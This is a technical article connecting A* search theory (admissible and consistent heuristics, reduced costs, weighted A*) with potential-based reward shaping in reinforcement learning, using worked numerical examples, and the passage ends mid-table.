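# Heuristic search theory and the safe use of progress signals in reinforcement learning

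## Progress estimates in search and in learning

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent, or learner) improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. The reward that defines the task often arrives only at the end. If a robot receives 1 for a finished job and 0 for anything else, the reward does not show which failed attempts came close. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the problem of sparse reward. A common remedy is a progress signal, which is extra reward given during the task and meant to indicate whether the learner is getting nearer to its goal. Sometimes an engineer writes the formula for this signal, and increasingly a trained model estimates progress instead. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, describes models that predict the probability of success from one image, estimate percentage progress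 from a video, compare two attempts, or write a reward program.

Adding a reward for progress can change which behaviour is best. The learner maximises total reward, so if it earns more by collecting progress rewards than by finishing the task, the behaviour with the highest total is not to finish. The mathematics that determines when a designer can add a progress signal without changing the best behaviour also appears in the theory of shortest paths, where the problem is how to use a guess about the remaining distance and still find the shortest route.

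### Shortest paths and A*

A shortest-path problem consists of a set of states, including a start and a goal, and steps between them, each with a length. The task is to find the route from the start to the goal with the smallest total length. Take a street map with a start S, a goal G and two junctions, A and B. The street from S to A is 3 units long and the street from A to G is 5. The street from S to B is 6 and the street from B to G is 4. The shortest route goes through A and is 8 units long, compared with 10 through B.

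On a map this size anyone can compare all the routes. On a large one nobody can, and Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, described a way to look at fewer of them. Their algorithm, A* (pronounced "A star"), uses three quantities for each state n:

- g(n), the cost of the cheapest route from the start to n found so far;
- h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal, called the heuristic;
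- f(n) = g(n) + h(n), an estimate of the cost of a whole route through n.

The true remaining cost, which the algorithm does not have, is h*(n).

A* keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet explored from. It takes the open state with the smallest f. If that state is a goal, A* stops and returns the route. Otherwise it expands the state by computing g and f for each neighbour and adding the new neighbours to the list. If A* finds a route with a smaller g to a state it has already expanded, it puts that state back on the list.

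On the street map, h can be the straight-line distance to G. Suppose this is 8 from S (the streets through A run straight to G), 5 from A and 3 from B. Expanding S gives f(A) = 3 + 5 = 8 and f(B) = 6 + 3 = 9. A* expands A, finds a route of length 8 to G, takes G from the list and stops without expanding B. Dijkstra's algorithm, which is equivalent to A* with h = 0 everywhere, would have expanded B before G, because B is 6 from the start and G is 8. The saving grows with the size of the map. In a grid example from *Informed Search*, lecture slides from Stanford University, the search covers 4,066 points with h = 0 and 1,277 with a distance estimate.

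A* stops when the goal has the smallest f on the list, which may be some time after the goal first appears there. Whether it has found the shortest route by then depends on h. Suppose the estimate at A were 8 instead of 5. Then f(A) = 11, so A* expands B first, finds G at a cost of 10, and stops because 10 is less than 11. It returns the longer route because the inflated estimate kept it from expanding A.

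A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost, so that h(n) ≤ h*(n) for every state. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* then always finds a cheapest route, provided every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. The heart of the proof is short. Until A* has finished the best route, some state on that route is open and has the correct g. Its h is no more than the truth, so its f is no more than the cost of the best route. A goal reached by a dearer route has a larger f, and A* cannot take it first. (The 1968 paper applies the word "admissible" to algorithms that always find a cheapest route. Later usage, including the Stanford slides, applies it to the heuristic.)

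Consistency is a stronger condition. A heuristic is consistent if it never falls by more than the cost of the step taken:

h(s) ≤ c(s,s') + h(s'), with h = 0 at the goal,

where c(s,s') is the cost of going from s to s'. Straight-line distance passes, because going from S to G by way of B cannot be shorter than going directly. To see a failure, keep the map and set h(B) = 1. This is still admissible, since the true remaining cost from B is 4. But the estimate at S was 8, and B is only 6 away, so the estimate has dropped by 7 over a step of 6. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael give an example with these same numbers, produced by a deliberately silly rule that uses straight-line distance for odd-numbered cities and 1 for even-numbered ones. With h(B) = 1, A* expands B before A, which is wasted work. It still returns the right route: when G appears at a cost of 10, A is waiting on the list with f =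 8.

Every consistent heuristic is admissible, because summing the inequality along a cheapest route cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves h(s) no larger than the route's cost. The example with h(B) = 1 shows that an admissible heuristic need not be consistent. With a consistent heuristic, A* also never reopens a state. The inequality can be rewritten as c(s,s') + h(s') − h(s) ≥ 0, where the left-hand side is the reduced cost of the step. This quantity is the link between search and reward.

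### Rewards, values and a change of sign

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ. A terminal state, where an episode ends, leads only to itself and gives no further reward. Unlike in the street map, an action may not lead where the learner intended, and the learner usually has to discover the probabilities and rewards by acting.

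A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the current state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones scaled down:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, the learner weighs all rewards equally. With γ just below 1, it slightly prefers to finish sooner. In an example from Murphy, γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1, given at the end. The discounted reward is 0.86 if the learner finishes in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

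The optimal value V*(s) is the largest expected return that any policy can obtain from state s. Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally from then on. Two equations tie them together:

Q*(s,a) = E[r + γV*(s')] and V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a),

where E is the average over possible next states s'. An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest Q*. Ties are common, so a task may have many optimal policies.

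A shortest-path problem is an MDP in which actions are deterministic, γ is 1, the goal is a terminal state, and the reward for each step is minus its cost. On the street map, V*(S) is −8, while Q* for setting off towards B is −10. Negating an estimate h of the remaining cost gives an estimate of value, Φ = −h. Φ gives each state a score and is called a potential function.

| In search (costs) | In learning (rewards, γ = 1) |
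|---|---|
| step cost c(s,s') | reward r = −c(s,s') |
| true remaining cost h* | optimal value V* = −h* |
| estimate h | potential Φ = −h |
| admissible: h ≤ h* | Φ ≥ V* |
| consistent: h(s) ≤ c(s,s') + h(s') | Φ(s) ≥ r + Φ(s') |

Changing the sign turns an underestimate of cost into an overestimate of value, which causes confusion between the two literatures. The straight-line distance from B to the goal is 3, but the true cost is 4, so the heuristic underestimates cost. The matching potential is −3 and the true value is −4, so the potential overestimates value. An admissible heuristic never overestimates cost, which means it never underestimates value, so Murphy defines an admissible heuristic as an upper bound on the optimal value function. "Optimistic" is the safer word because in both literatures it means that the goal looks at least as close as it is.

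### Three ways to pay for progress

A designer who has a score for each state must still decide what to reward. The following example shows how much this choice matters. It is adapted from Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Four positions stand in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move forwards or backwards gives a reward of −1, except the last move into the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted, so walking straight from the first position to the goal earns a total of 97. The positions have scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a score of 9.

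One option is to reward the learner at every step with the current level of the score. A learner at position 4 can then step back to 3 and return, collecting 6 and 9 minus 2 for the moves, a net gain of 13. It can repeat this as often as it likes, so it always gains by delaying the finish. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, avoids this problem by giving its completion bonus only once, on the first step at which the completion condition holds. A bulb in its socket stays there, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for standing still until time ran out.

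Another option is to use a step score, a reward for each step judged good in itself. Suppose every forward move from one position to the next earns an extra 3, while backward moves and the last move into the goal earn nothing extra. Stepping back and forward again now gains 3 and loses 2. The agent can repeat this net gain of 1, so with no discounting and no time limit, the total eventually exceeds any fixed reward. In practice, a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 rode in circles because it was rewarded for heading towards its goal and not penalized for heading away.

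The remaining option is to reward the change in the score. Between the four positions, a forward move earns 3 and a backward move loses 3, so a round trip still loses 2 in total, as it did without the signal. The last move earns nothing extra, because position 4 and the goal both have a score of 9. Every route from the first position to the goal gains the same 9, because the scores in between cancel. On a run that goes straight to the goal, this scheme and the step score give identical rewards. They differ only when the learner moves backward, so a designer who looks only at successful runs will not see the difference.

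With discounting, potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses a model's prediction of a robot's progress, made from observations of the robot, as the potential. It adds the discounted change in that prediction to the robot's ordinary reward and sets the potential to zero at terminal states.

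### What "safe" means

The task reward is the reward that defines the task, before anyone adds a progress signal. Here, a progress signal is safe if adding it to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This property is usually called policy invariance, and Skalse and colleagues also treat it as a property of the whole set of optimal policies.

The street map shows why the second half of the definition is needed. Suppose the learner's reward includes the level of Φ = −h for each state it enters. The route through A then receives −8 from the streets and −5 from the score at A, for a total of −13. The route through B receives −10 and −3, also −13. The two routes are now tied for optimal, and a learner might settle on either, even though the route through A is shorter. Adding the change in Φ instead raises each route's street total by 8, which keeps the routes 2 apart.

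*Tev* (2026), which describes progress rewards for agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up the safety of policy invariance so that partial progress is rewarded in its own right. Its reward has the weaker property that any attempt that passes the task's final check scores higher than any attempt that fails it. That may be a sensible trade when a learner almost never succeeds, but the reward can change the order of two passing attempts or two failing ones.

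Whether a signal is safe is also separate from whether it speeds up learning. If the scores in the row of positions are reversed to 9, 6, 3, 0, with 0 at the goal, and the learner receives the change in score as a reward, every route from the first position to the goal loses 9, so the best policy stays the same. But a beginner loses 4 for each early step towards the goal and gains 2 for each step away, which discourages it from moving towards the goal. An unsafe signal may well get a learner to the goal sooner early in training.

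A safe progress signal preserves the optimal policies of whatever task reward it is added to, even if that reward is the wrong one. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael made the equivalent point about search. An algorithm that finds the route with the fewest steps solves the wrong problem if the traveller cares about distance, and they held whoever builds the model responsible for checking. Murphy repeats a well-known thought experiment in which a designer rewards an agent for making as many paper clips as possible, and the optimal policy converts the whole world into a paper clip factory. That policy would still be optimal if a safe progress signal were added to the reward.

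## How a heuristic reweights a search without changing the shortest path

The reduced cost of a step, c(s,s') + h(s') − h(s), is its cost plus the change in the heuristic estimate. A step that costs 4 has a reduced cost of 0 if it lowers the estimate by 4. Its reduced cost stays at 4 if the estimate doesn't change and exceeds 4 if the estimate rises. The negative of the reduced cost is the reward a learner receives under potential-based shaping when γ = 1.

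To see what this does to a whole route, add the reduced costs along S → A → G:

[c(S,A) + h(A) − h(S)] + [c(A,G) + h(G) − h(A)] = c(S,A) + c(A,G) + h(G) − h(S).

The two h(A) terms cancel. On a route with more steps, the same happens at every state in between, since each is the end of one step and the start of the next. If h(G) = 0, the total is the route's original length minus h(S). Every route from S to G therefore gets shorter by the same amount, so the shortest route doesn't change.

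Nothing in this argument requires h to be a good estimate. It could be a table of random numbers. Goldberg and Harrelson, in *Computing the Shortest Path*, state the result for any function π that assigns a real number to each state: every route from x to y changes in length by π(y) − π(x). (They call π a potential function. It has the sign of h, which is the opposite of Φ.)

### A graph with two routes

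Suppose the edges from S to A and from S to B have lengths 1 and 4, and the edges from A and B to the goal G have lengths 5 and 1. The route through A has length 6 and the route through B has length 5. Let h(S) = 5, h(A) = 4 and h(G) = 0. For B, we compare the correct estimate, h(B) = 1, with a large overestimate, h(B) = 9.

| | Cost | Reduced cost if h(B) = 1 | Reduced cost if h(B) = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
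| S → A | 1 | 1 + 4 − 5 = 0 | 0 |
| A → G | 5 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 | 1 |
| S → B | 4 | 4 + 1 − 5 = 0 | 4 + 9 − 5 = 8 |
| B → G | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 9 = −8 |
| Route through A | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Route through B | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both routes become shorter by 5, which is h(S), and the route through B remains the shorter one by 1 in every column. The overestimate makes the step into B look too long and the step out of it look too short by the same amount, so the two errors cancel.

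A* nevertheless gets the wrong answer in the last column. With h(B) = 1, expanding S gives f(A) = 1 + 4 = 5 and f(B) = 4 + 1 = 5. Whichever state A* expands first, it finds the route costing 5 before it stops. With h(B) = 9, f(B) is 13. A* expands A, adds G to the list with f(G) = 6, and stops because 6 is the smallest f on the list. It never takes the step from B to G, whose reduced cost of −8 would have cancelled the 8 on the step from S to B.

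Reweighting never changes which path is best, but a bad heuristic can make A* stop before finding it. Lelarge's *A\*, algorithm* considers a variant that keeps going until its list is empty. That variant finds the cheapest route on any finite graph with positive step costs, whatever the heuristic, so A* can fail only by taking the goal off the list too early. In the example, the variant would go on to expand B and lower the cost of G from 6 to 5.

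The size of the error also matters. A* stops too early here only if f(B) = 4 + h(B) is more than 6, so any estimate below 2 is harmless even though the true value is 1. More generally, let C* be the cost of the cheapest route, and suppose that no estimate exceeds the true value by more than e. Until A* finishes, some open state on a cheapest route has the correct g, so its f is at most C* + e, and A* cannot stop at a goal that costs more than that. With h(B) = 9, the error is 8 and the limit is 13, and A* would have accepted a route through A costing 12.

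### A* is Dijkstra's algorithm on reduced costs

Dijkstra's algorithm always expands the open state nearest to the start. If no step has a negative length, that state's distance is final, because any other path to it would pass through an open state at least as far away and could not get shorter from there.

Now run Dijkstra's algorithm on the reduced costs. By the cancellation along a path, the reduced distance to a state n is

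g(n) + h(n) − h(S) = f(n) − h(S).

Since h(S) is a constant, the state with the smallest reduced distance also has the smallest f, so A* would take the same state. The two algorithms also agree when they find a second route to a state, because reweighting shifts both routes' costs by the same amount. The Stanford slides match the two algorithms line by line in this way. Ye, Han and Lin add in *A Note on the Connection between the Primal-Dual and the A\* Algorithm* that both must break ties by the same rule. Goldberg and Harrelson credit Ira Pohl with observing the equivalence.

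A heuristic is consistent exactly when every reduced cost is non-negative, which is the condition Dijkstra's algorithm needs to work on the reweighted graph.

This also explains why a good heuristic saves so much effort. On a map, plain Dijkstra explores a growing disc around the start until it reaches the goal. Reduced costs shorten steps towards the goal and lengthen steps away from it, which narrows the disc. If h were perfect, every step on a shortest path to the goal would have a reduced cost of 0, and every other step would have a positive one. Goldberg and Harrelson prove that raising a consistent heuristic never makes the search larger, as long as the heuristic stays consistent and the search breaks ties in a fixed order.

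Their own way of raising it is to choose a few landmarks on the map, perhaps 16, and compute the distance between each landmark and everywhere else in advance. If a state is 100 from a landmark and the goal is 30 from the same landmark, the state must be at least 70 from the goal, because otherwise the route to the landmark through the goal would be shorter than 100. The largest such bound over all landmarks is a consistent heuristic. On a road network of 3,000,000 vertices, their best algorithm typically scanned 10,000 vertices to find a shortest path 1,000 vertices long.

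A consistent heuristic is admissible, so h(S) is a lower bound on the cost of any route. Ye and colleagues express this through linear programming. The dual of the shortest-path problem is to choose a number π for each state so that π(G) − π(S) is as large as possible and no step raises π by more than the step's cost. The maximum equals the length of the shortest path. If h is consistent, setting π to −h, which is the potential Φ, satisfies the constraint and makes π(G) − π(S) equal to h(S). In the example with h(B) = 1, h(S) is 5, so no route costs less than 5, and the search only has to find a route that costs exactly 5.

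### Johnson's reweighting

The same cancellation is useful even when h is not an estimate. Dijkstra's algorithm can fail on graphs with negative step costs. In 1977 Donald Johnson published a method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of states in such a graph, provided no loop has a negative total cost. The method adds an artificial start with a step of cost 0 to every state, and computes the distance d(s) from there to each state s with the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which is slower than Dijkstra's but handles negative costs. It then sets h(s) = −d(s) and reweights each step to cost c(s,s') + d(s) − d(s'). No new cost is negative, because d(s') is never more than d(s) + c(s,s'). Bellman-Ford runs only once, and Dijkstra's algorithm can then run from every state in turn.

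The last column of the table, with its step of −8, can serve as a test. S, A and B are all at distance 0 from the artificial start, and G is at −8 by way of B. The second reweighting therefore adds 8 to each step into G and leaves the other steps unchanged. The steps on the route through A now have weights 0 and 9, and those on the route through B have weights 8 and 0. Dijkstra's algorithm returns the route through B, which has a total weight of 8, compared with 9 for the route through A. The gap between the routes is still 1 after two reweightings, even though one of them used a badly wrong number.

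### What admissibility and consistency each guarantee

The Stanford slides show that the reduced distance from any state n to the goal is h*(n) − h(n). If h is admissible, this distance is never negative, even though individual steps may have negative reduced costs. When A* takes the goal off the list, every open state is at least as far from the start in reduced distance, and continuing from it cannot lower the total, so A* can safely stop. With h(B) = 9, the reduced distance from B to the goal was −8, and stopping was not safe. An optimistic estimate keeps A* from ruling out a promising state before examining it, and optimism serves a similar purpose in the theory of exploration.

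Consistency prevents reopening because A* has then already found the shortest route to a state when it first expands that state. *Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice* (Felner, Zahavi and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example of what happens without consistency. With the states labelled S, P, Q and G, the step lengths are 1 for S → P, 3 for S → Q, 1 for P → Q and 5 for Q → G. The estimates h(P) = 6 and h(Q) = 1 are both admissible, but the step from P to Q has a reduced cost of 1 + 1 − 6 = −4.

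After expanding S, A* has f(P) = 7 and f(Q) = 4. It expands Q first and finds a path of length 8 to the goal. Since f(P) is less than 8, A* expands P next and finds that Q is 2 from the start, not 3. It puts Q back on the open list, expands it again, and finds a path of length 7 to the goal.

Wasted expansions can compound. In 1977 Alberto Martelli constructed a family of graphs in which each additional state roughly doubles the number of expansions. Felner and colleagues list every expansion for one of these graphs, which has five states besides the goal. A* makes 16 expansions, eight of them of the same state. One state on the shortest path has such a high estimate that A* expands it only after trying every route through the others. Expanding it then reveals a shorter path to all of them, so the entire sequence starts again. With N states, the number of expansions can grow as fast as 2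 to the power N, even though the heuristic is admissible and the answer is correct.

However, Felner and colleagues use a counting argument to prove that the exponential case requires unusual graphs. Suppose that all costs are whole numbers. A* re-expands a state only after finding a lower-cost route to it, so each re-expansion lowers that state's g by at least 1. If A* makes M expansions of N different states, it re-expands some state at least (M − N)/N times, and that state's g falls by at least as much. A* can delay expanding the lower-cost route that long only if some state on it has a heuristic estimate at least as large as the total fall in g. Exponentially many expansions therefore require exponentially large heuristic values and solution costs. If no step costs more than m, A* makes at most N + N·m·(N − 1) expansions. Felner and colleagues note that nobody had reported the exponential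 behaviour in a real application.

Martelli's remedy, an algorithm called B, reduces the worst case to the square of the number of states, which can still be slow. B records the largest f it has expanded so far, and whenever the list contains states with a smaller f, it chooses among them by g alone. *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (Helmert, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that reduces the worst case further. The method sets a budget of expansions, looks for the highest cost limit that it can search completely within the budget, and doubles the budget if that is not enough to find a solution. It expands no state twice within a pass. When costs are whole numbers, the total number of expansions is at most proportional to N log C*, where N counts the states that A* could reach without f exceeding C*. On a graph of about 20,000 states designed to cause re-expansion,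 A* and B each made 75 million expansions. The new method made fewer than 800,000 at every setting tested, and 36,093 at the best one.

A simpler remedy is to forbid re-expansion and accept a worse route. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer bound how much worse in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*. They define a step's inconsistency as the amount by which its reduced cost falls below zero, or 0 if the reduced cost is not negative. The returned route then exceeds the optimal cost by at most the total inconsistency along an optimal route, excluding the first step. In the example with P and Q, this total is 4, and a search that ignored the shortcut to Q would return the route of cost 8, which is 1 above the optimum. On Martelli's graphs, the search would expand each state at most once and return a route with at most one and a half times the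 optimal cost.

How much consistency matters in practice depends on where the heuristic comes from. Straight-line distances and landmark bounds are automatically consistent. Other heuristics are lookup tables of exact distances in a simplified version of a puzzle, which programmers sometimes compress by grouping entries and keeping the lowest value in each group. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) notes that this preserves admissibility. However, it can break consistency, because neighbouring states may land in groups with very different minimums.

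Heuristics computed by neural networks can also be inconsistent. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) describes networks that estimate the remaining distance in puzzles, with a fixed safety margin subtracted from every estimate to keep it below the true distance. The margin doesn't affect consistency, because subtracting the same number from h(s) and h(s') leaves the reduced cost of the step between them unchanged. A* still rarely reopened states in the puzzles tested, apparently because the networks' errors varied smoothly from one state to the next, but no theorem guarantees this. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* (2025) shows that if the heuristic changes during the search, A* may reopen states even under a suitable form of consistency, unless it also re-evaluates the states on its list.

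Consistency also determines whether another algorithm could do better than A* with the same information. Holte and Zilles (2019), in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\**, revisit results on this from 1985. If the heuristic is consistent, and leaving aside some problems with ties, any algorithm that finds a shortest path with every admissible heuristic must expand at least the states that A* expands. The 1985 work made a similar claim for heuristics that are admissible but not necessarily consistent, comparing A* with a narrower class of algorithms. Holte and Zilles give a counterexample, in which another algorithm first does some work to raise one needlessly low estimate and can then skip a state that A* has to expand.

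### Weighted A*

Designers sometimes break admissibility on purpose. Weighted A*, which Pohl introduced in 1970, ranks states by g(n) + w·h(n), where w is at least 1. A larger w favours states that seem close to the goal, so the search often finds a solution sooner. If h is admissible, the route it returns is at most w times as long as the shortest one.

Thayer and Ruml (2008), in *Faster Than Weighted A\**, give a short proof, which uses the same open state as the proof for ordinary A*. Before the search finishes, some state p on a cheapest route is open and has the correct g. Since h is admissible, g(p) + h(p) ≤ C*. Then

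g(p) + w·h(p) ≤ w·(g(p) + h(p)) ≤ w·C*,

where the first inequality holds because w is at least 1. When the algorithm takes a goal off the list, the goal's score is no higher than p's. The goal has h = 0, so its score is the cost of the route found, and that cost is at most w·C*.

In the example with P and Q, w = 2 raises the score of P to 1 + 12 = 13, so the algorithm finds a route of length 8 through Q and stops before it expands P. The shortest route has length 7, so the answer is well within the limit of 14. The weighted heuristic still assigns one number to each state, so reweighting by w·h leaves the route through P the shortest. The search missed that route because it stopped too soon, as it did with h(B) = 9.

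*Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (Holte, Majadas and colleagues, 2019) reports broad agreement that solutions tend to be much better than the bound. This is because the weight multiplies only the estimated part of the route, so the first inequality in the proof is strict unless g(p) is 0 or w is 1, and the slack grows as the search moves away from the start. Thayer and Ruml exploit the slack by searching with a higher weight than the user asked for, then checking the answer using ordinary f = g + h. The smallest f on the list can never exceed C*, so a route meets the bound once its cost is within w times that smallest f. On planning problems with tight bounds, this often halved the search.

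A greedier search may not be faster. Multiplying a consistent heuristic by w can make it inconsistent, because a step that lowered h by its full cost now lowers w·h by w times its cost. The search may then have to re-expand states again, which can cancel the savings. Valenzano and colleagues measured this effect on 35,360 pathfinding problems, using maps with random obstacles covering 40% of their area. The expansion counts below are relative to ordinary A*.

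| Weight | Expansions, reopening forbidden | Expansions, reopening allowed | Re-expansions as a share of those with reopening allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.52 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.17 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.28 | 91% |

With a weight of 10 and reopening allowed, the search did more than three times the work of A* and returned routes that were on average 12% longer than optimal. Without reopening, it did less than a third of the work of A*, and the routes were 18% longer than optimal. At this weight, the guarantee allows routes up to ten times the optimal length. It holds even without reopening, provided that the unweighted heuristic is consistent.

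## How potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy

Reweighting a graph with a heuristic leaves the shortest path unchanged because the estimates at intermediate states cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, where an action can lead to any of several states, later rewards may count for less, and an episode may never end.

Let F(s,a,s') be the extra reward that the learner receives when action a takes it from state s to state s'. The signal F is potential-based if some function Φ of the state satisfies

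F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every transition. The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency. If F is potential-based, every policy that is optimal with F is also optimal without it, and vice versa.
- Necessity. If F is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the theorem in this form. For γ = 1, Klassen also assumes that the task has a terminal state and that every policy eventually reaches it.

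The formula for F contains no transition probabilities, so a designer can use it without knowing how the world responds to the learner's actions. Φ also doesn't have to be accurate, or even related to the goal.

### Two proofs of sufficiency

Suppose the learner passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Over these three steps, the signal adds the following to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

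The reward for arriving at s₁ cancels the penalty for leaving it, and the same happens at s₂. The formula needs the γ in front of Φ(s') because the penalty comes one step after the reward, so it is discounted by an extra factor of γ.

After T steps, the signal's discounted total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) completes the argument for tasks that never end. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded (all its values lie between two fixed numbers), the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The signal then adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, whatever happens after the first state. Since the learner doesn't choose s₀, every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount.

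The condition that Φ is bounded matters only when there are infinitely many states. Take γ = ½ and states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with Φ = 2ⁿ at state n. A learner that always moves right earns ½ · 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2ⁿ = 0 from the signal at every step. A learner that stays at state 0 earns −½ at every step, for a discounted total of −1. The signal therefore gives moving right an advantage of 1. If staying is better under the task reward, but by less than 1, the signal changes the optimal policy even though it has the right form. Φ is bounded whenever there are finitely many states or a model scores progress between 0 and 1.

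The second proof, which Klassen sets out, works with values instead of whole trajectories. It starts from the equation for Q*, the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ max over a' of Q*(s',a')].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s') and subtract it again. Because Φ(s') doesn't depend on the next action a', the subtraction can go inside the maximum:

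Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of (Q*(s',a') − Φ(s'))].

The first three terms in the average are the shaped reward. So Q* − Φ satisfies the equation that defines the optimal values of the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, which gives

Q*_shaped(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s).

In any state, shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action. The best action therefore stays the best, tied actions stay tied, and an action that was worse by 0.3 is still worse by 0.3. Klassen notes that the same subtraction applies to the values of any policy, optimal or not, so a policy that comes within 0.3 of the optimum in the shaped task also comes within 0.3 of it in the original. This is useful because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy.

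A similar argument covers endless tasks without discounting, in which the learner maximises its average reward per step. Over T steps the signal adds a total of Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Because this total is bounded, dividing it by T gives an amount that approaches zero as T grows, so the signal doesn't change the long-run average reward of any policy. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) uses potential-based shaping in this setting.

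### What the necessity half rules out

In the earlier graph, the route through A has steps of 1 and 5, and the route through B has steps of 4 and 1. If a designer adds a bonus of 2 to only the step from S to A, the total reward is −6 + 2 = −4 through A and −5 through B, so the bonus changes the optimal policy from the route through B to the route through A.

This bonus cannot be potential-based, because with γ = 1 a potential-based signal adds the same amount, Φ(G) − Φ(S), to both routes, whereas the bonus adds 2 to one and 0 to the other.

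But if the edge from A to G had length 9, the totals with the same bonus would be −8 and −5, and the route through B would remain optimal. The theorem guarantees only that a signal that isn't potential-based changes the optimum in some task. Even a small bonus can do this. A bonus of 0.1 is harmless on the original graph, but if it were added to a route of length 5.05, that route would score better than one of length 5.

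Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the theorem does not require every useful signal to be potential-based. No other form is guaranteed to be safe for all transition dynamics, but a designer who knows more about the task or restricts the signal in other ways may have other safe options. Ng, Harada and Russell state the same caveat in their abstract. They also mention that multiplying the task reward by a positive constant is always safe. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged but gives the learner no new information about its progress.

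The original proof of necessity assumes that any state may lead to any other, but designers usually know more than that. For example, a designer who doesn't know where a building's walls are still knows that a robot can't jump from one floor to another. Jenner and colleagues prove that this sort of knowledge usually doesn't let the designer safely use other kinds of shaping.

Their argument borrows an idea from physics. The work needed to lift a weight depends on where it starts and finishes, and the path makes no difference. They call a reward conservative if any two endless trajectories from the same state have the same discounted total. (A task with an end also fits, because the terminal state can lead to itself forever with no reward.) A potential-based signal with a bounded Φ is conservative, by the cancellation above. To prove the converse, take a conservative signal F and let Φ(s)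 be minus its total from s onwards. The total from s is the reward for the next step plus γ times the total from s', so

−Φ(s) = F(s,a,s') − γΦ(s'),

which rearranges to F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

So if a signal is not potential-based, it must add different totals to two trajectories that start from the same state. If the task reward slightly favours the trajectory with the lower total, the signal can change which trajectory is best. The learner must be able to choose between the two, so Jenner and colleagues assume that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. Under this assumption, potential-based shaping with a bounded Φ is still the only additive signal that is safe for every task consistent with what the designer knows.

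The assumption can fail where only chance decides what happens. For example, a game might open with a coin toss and then continue in the same way whichever side comes up. A bonus for heads is not potential-based, but it cannot change the best policy, because the learner has no influence on the toss.

We can also test whether a signal is potential-based without finding Φ. Jenner and colleagues call two two-step routes with the same start and end a diamond, as in the graph with S, A, B and G. They call the difference between a signal's totals on the two routes its curl. A potential-based signal has zero curl on every diamond, so the bonus of 2, which has a curl of 2 on this one, is not potential-based. On graphs where any two steps out of a state can rejoin one step later, any signal with zero curl on every diamond is potential-based.

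### Shaped rewards are reduced costs with the sign reversed

In a shortest-path problem, γ is 1, the reward for a step is −c(s,s') and the potential is Φ = −h. The shaped reward is then

r + Φ(s') − Φ(s) = −c(s,s') − h(s') + h(s) = −[c(s,s') + h(s') − h(s)].

This is the negative of the reduced cost. The search convention that h = 0 at the goal becomes a terminal potential of zero, which matters when a task can end in more than one way.

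*Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) applies this match by giving learners shaping rewards computed from general-purpose planning heuristics. Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions from a symbolic description of a problem, and planners have long used these heuristics for it.

Here is the graph again as a learning problem, with Φ(S) = −5, Φ(A) = −4 and Φ(G) = 0. The correct potential for B is −1. Setting Φ(B) = −9 corresponds to the large overestimate h(B) = 9, which made A* return the wrong route.

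| | Task reward | Shaped reward if Φ(B) = −1 | Shaped reward if Φ(B) = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → A | −1 | −1 − 4 + 5 = 0 | 0 |
| A → G | −5 | −5 + 0 + 4 = −1 | −1 |
| S → B | −4 | −4 − 1 + 5 = 0 | −4 − 9 + 5 = −8 |
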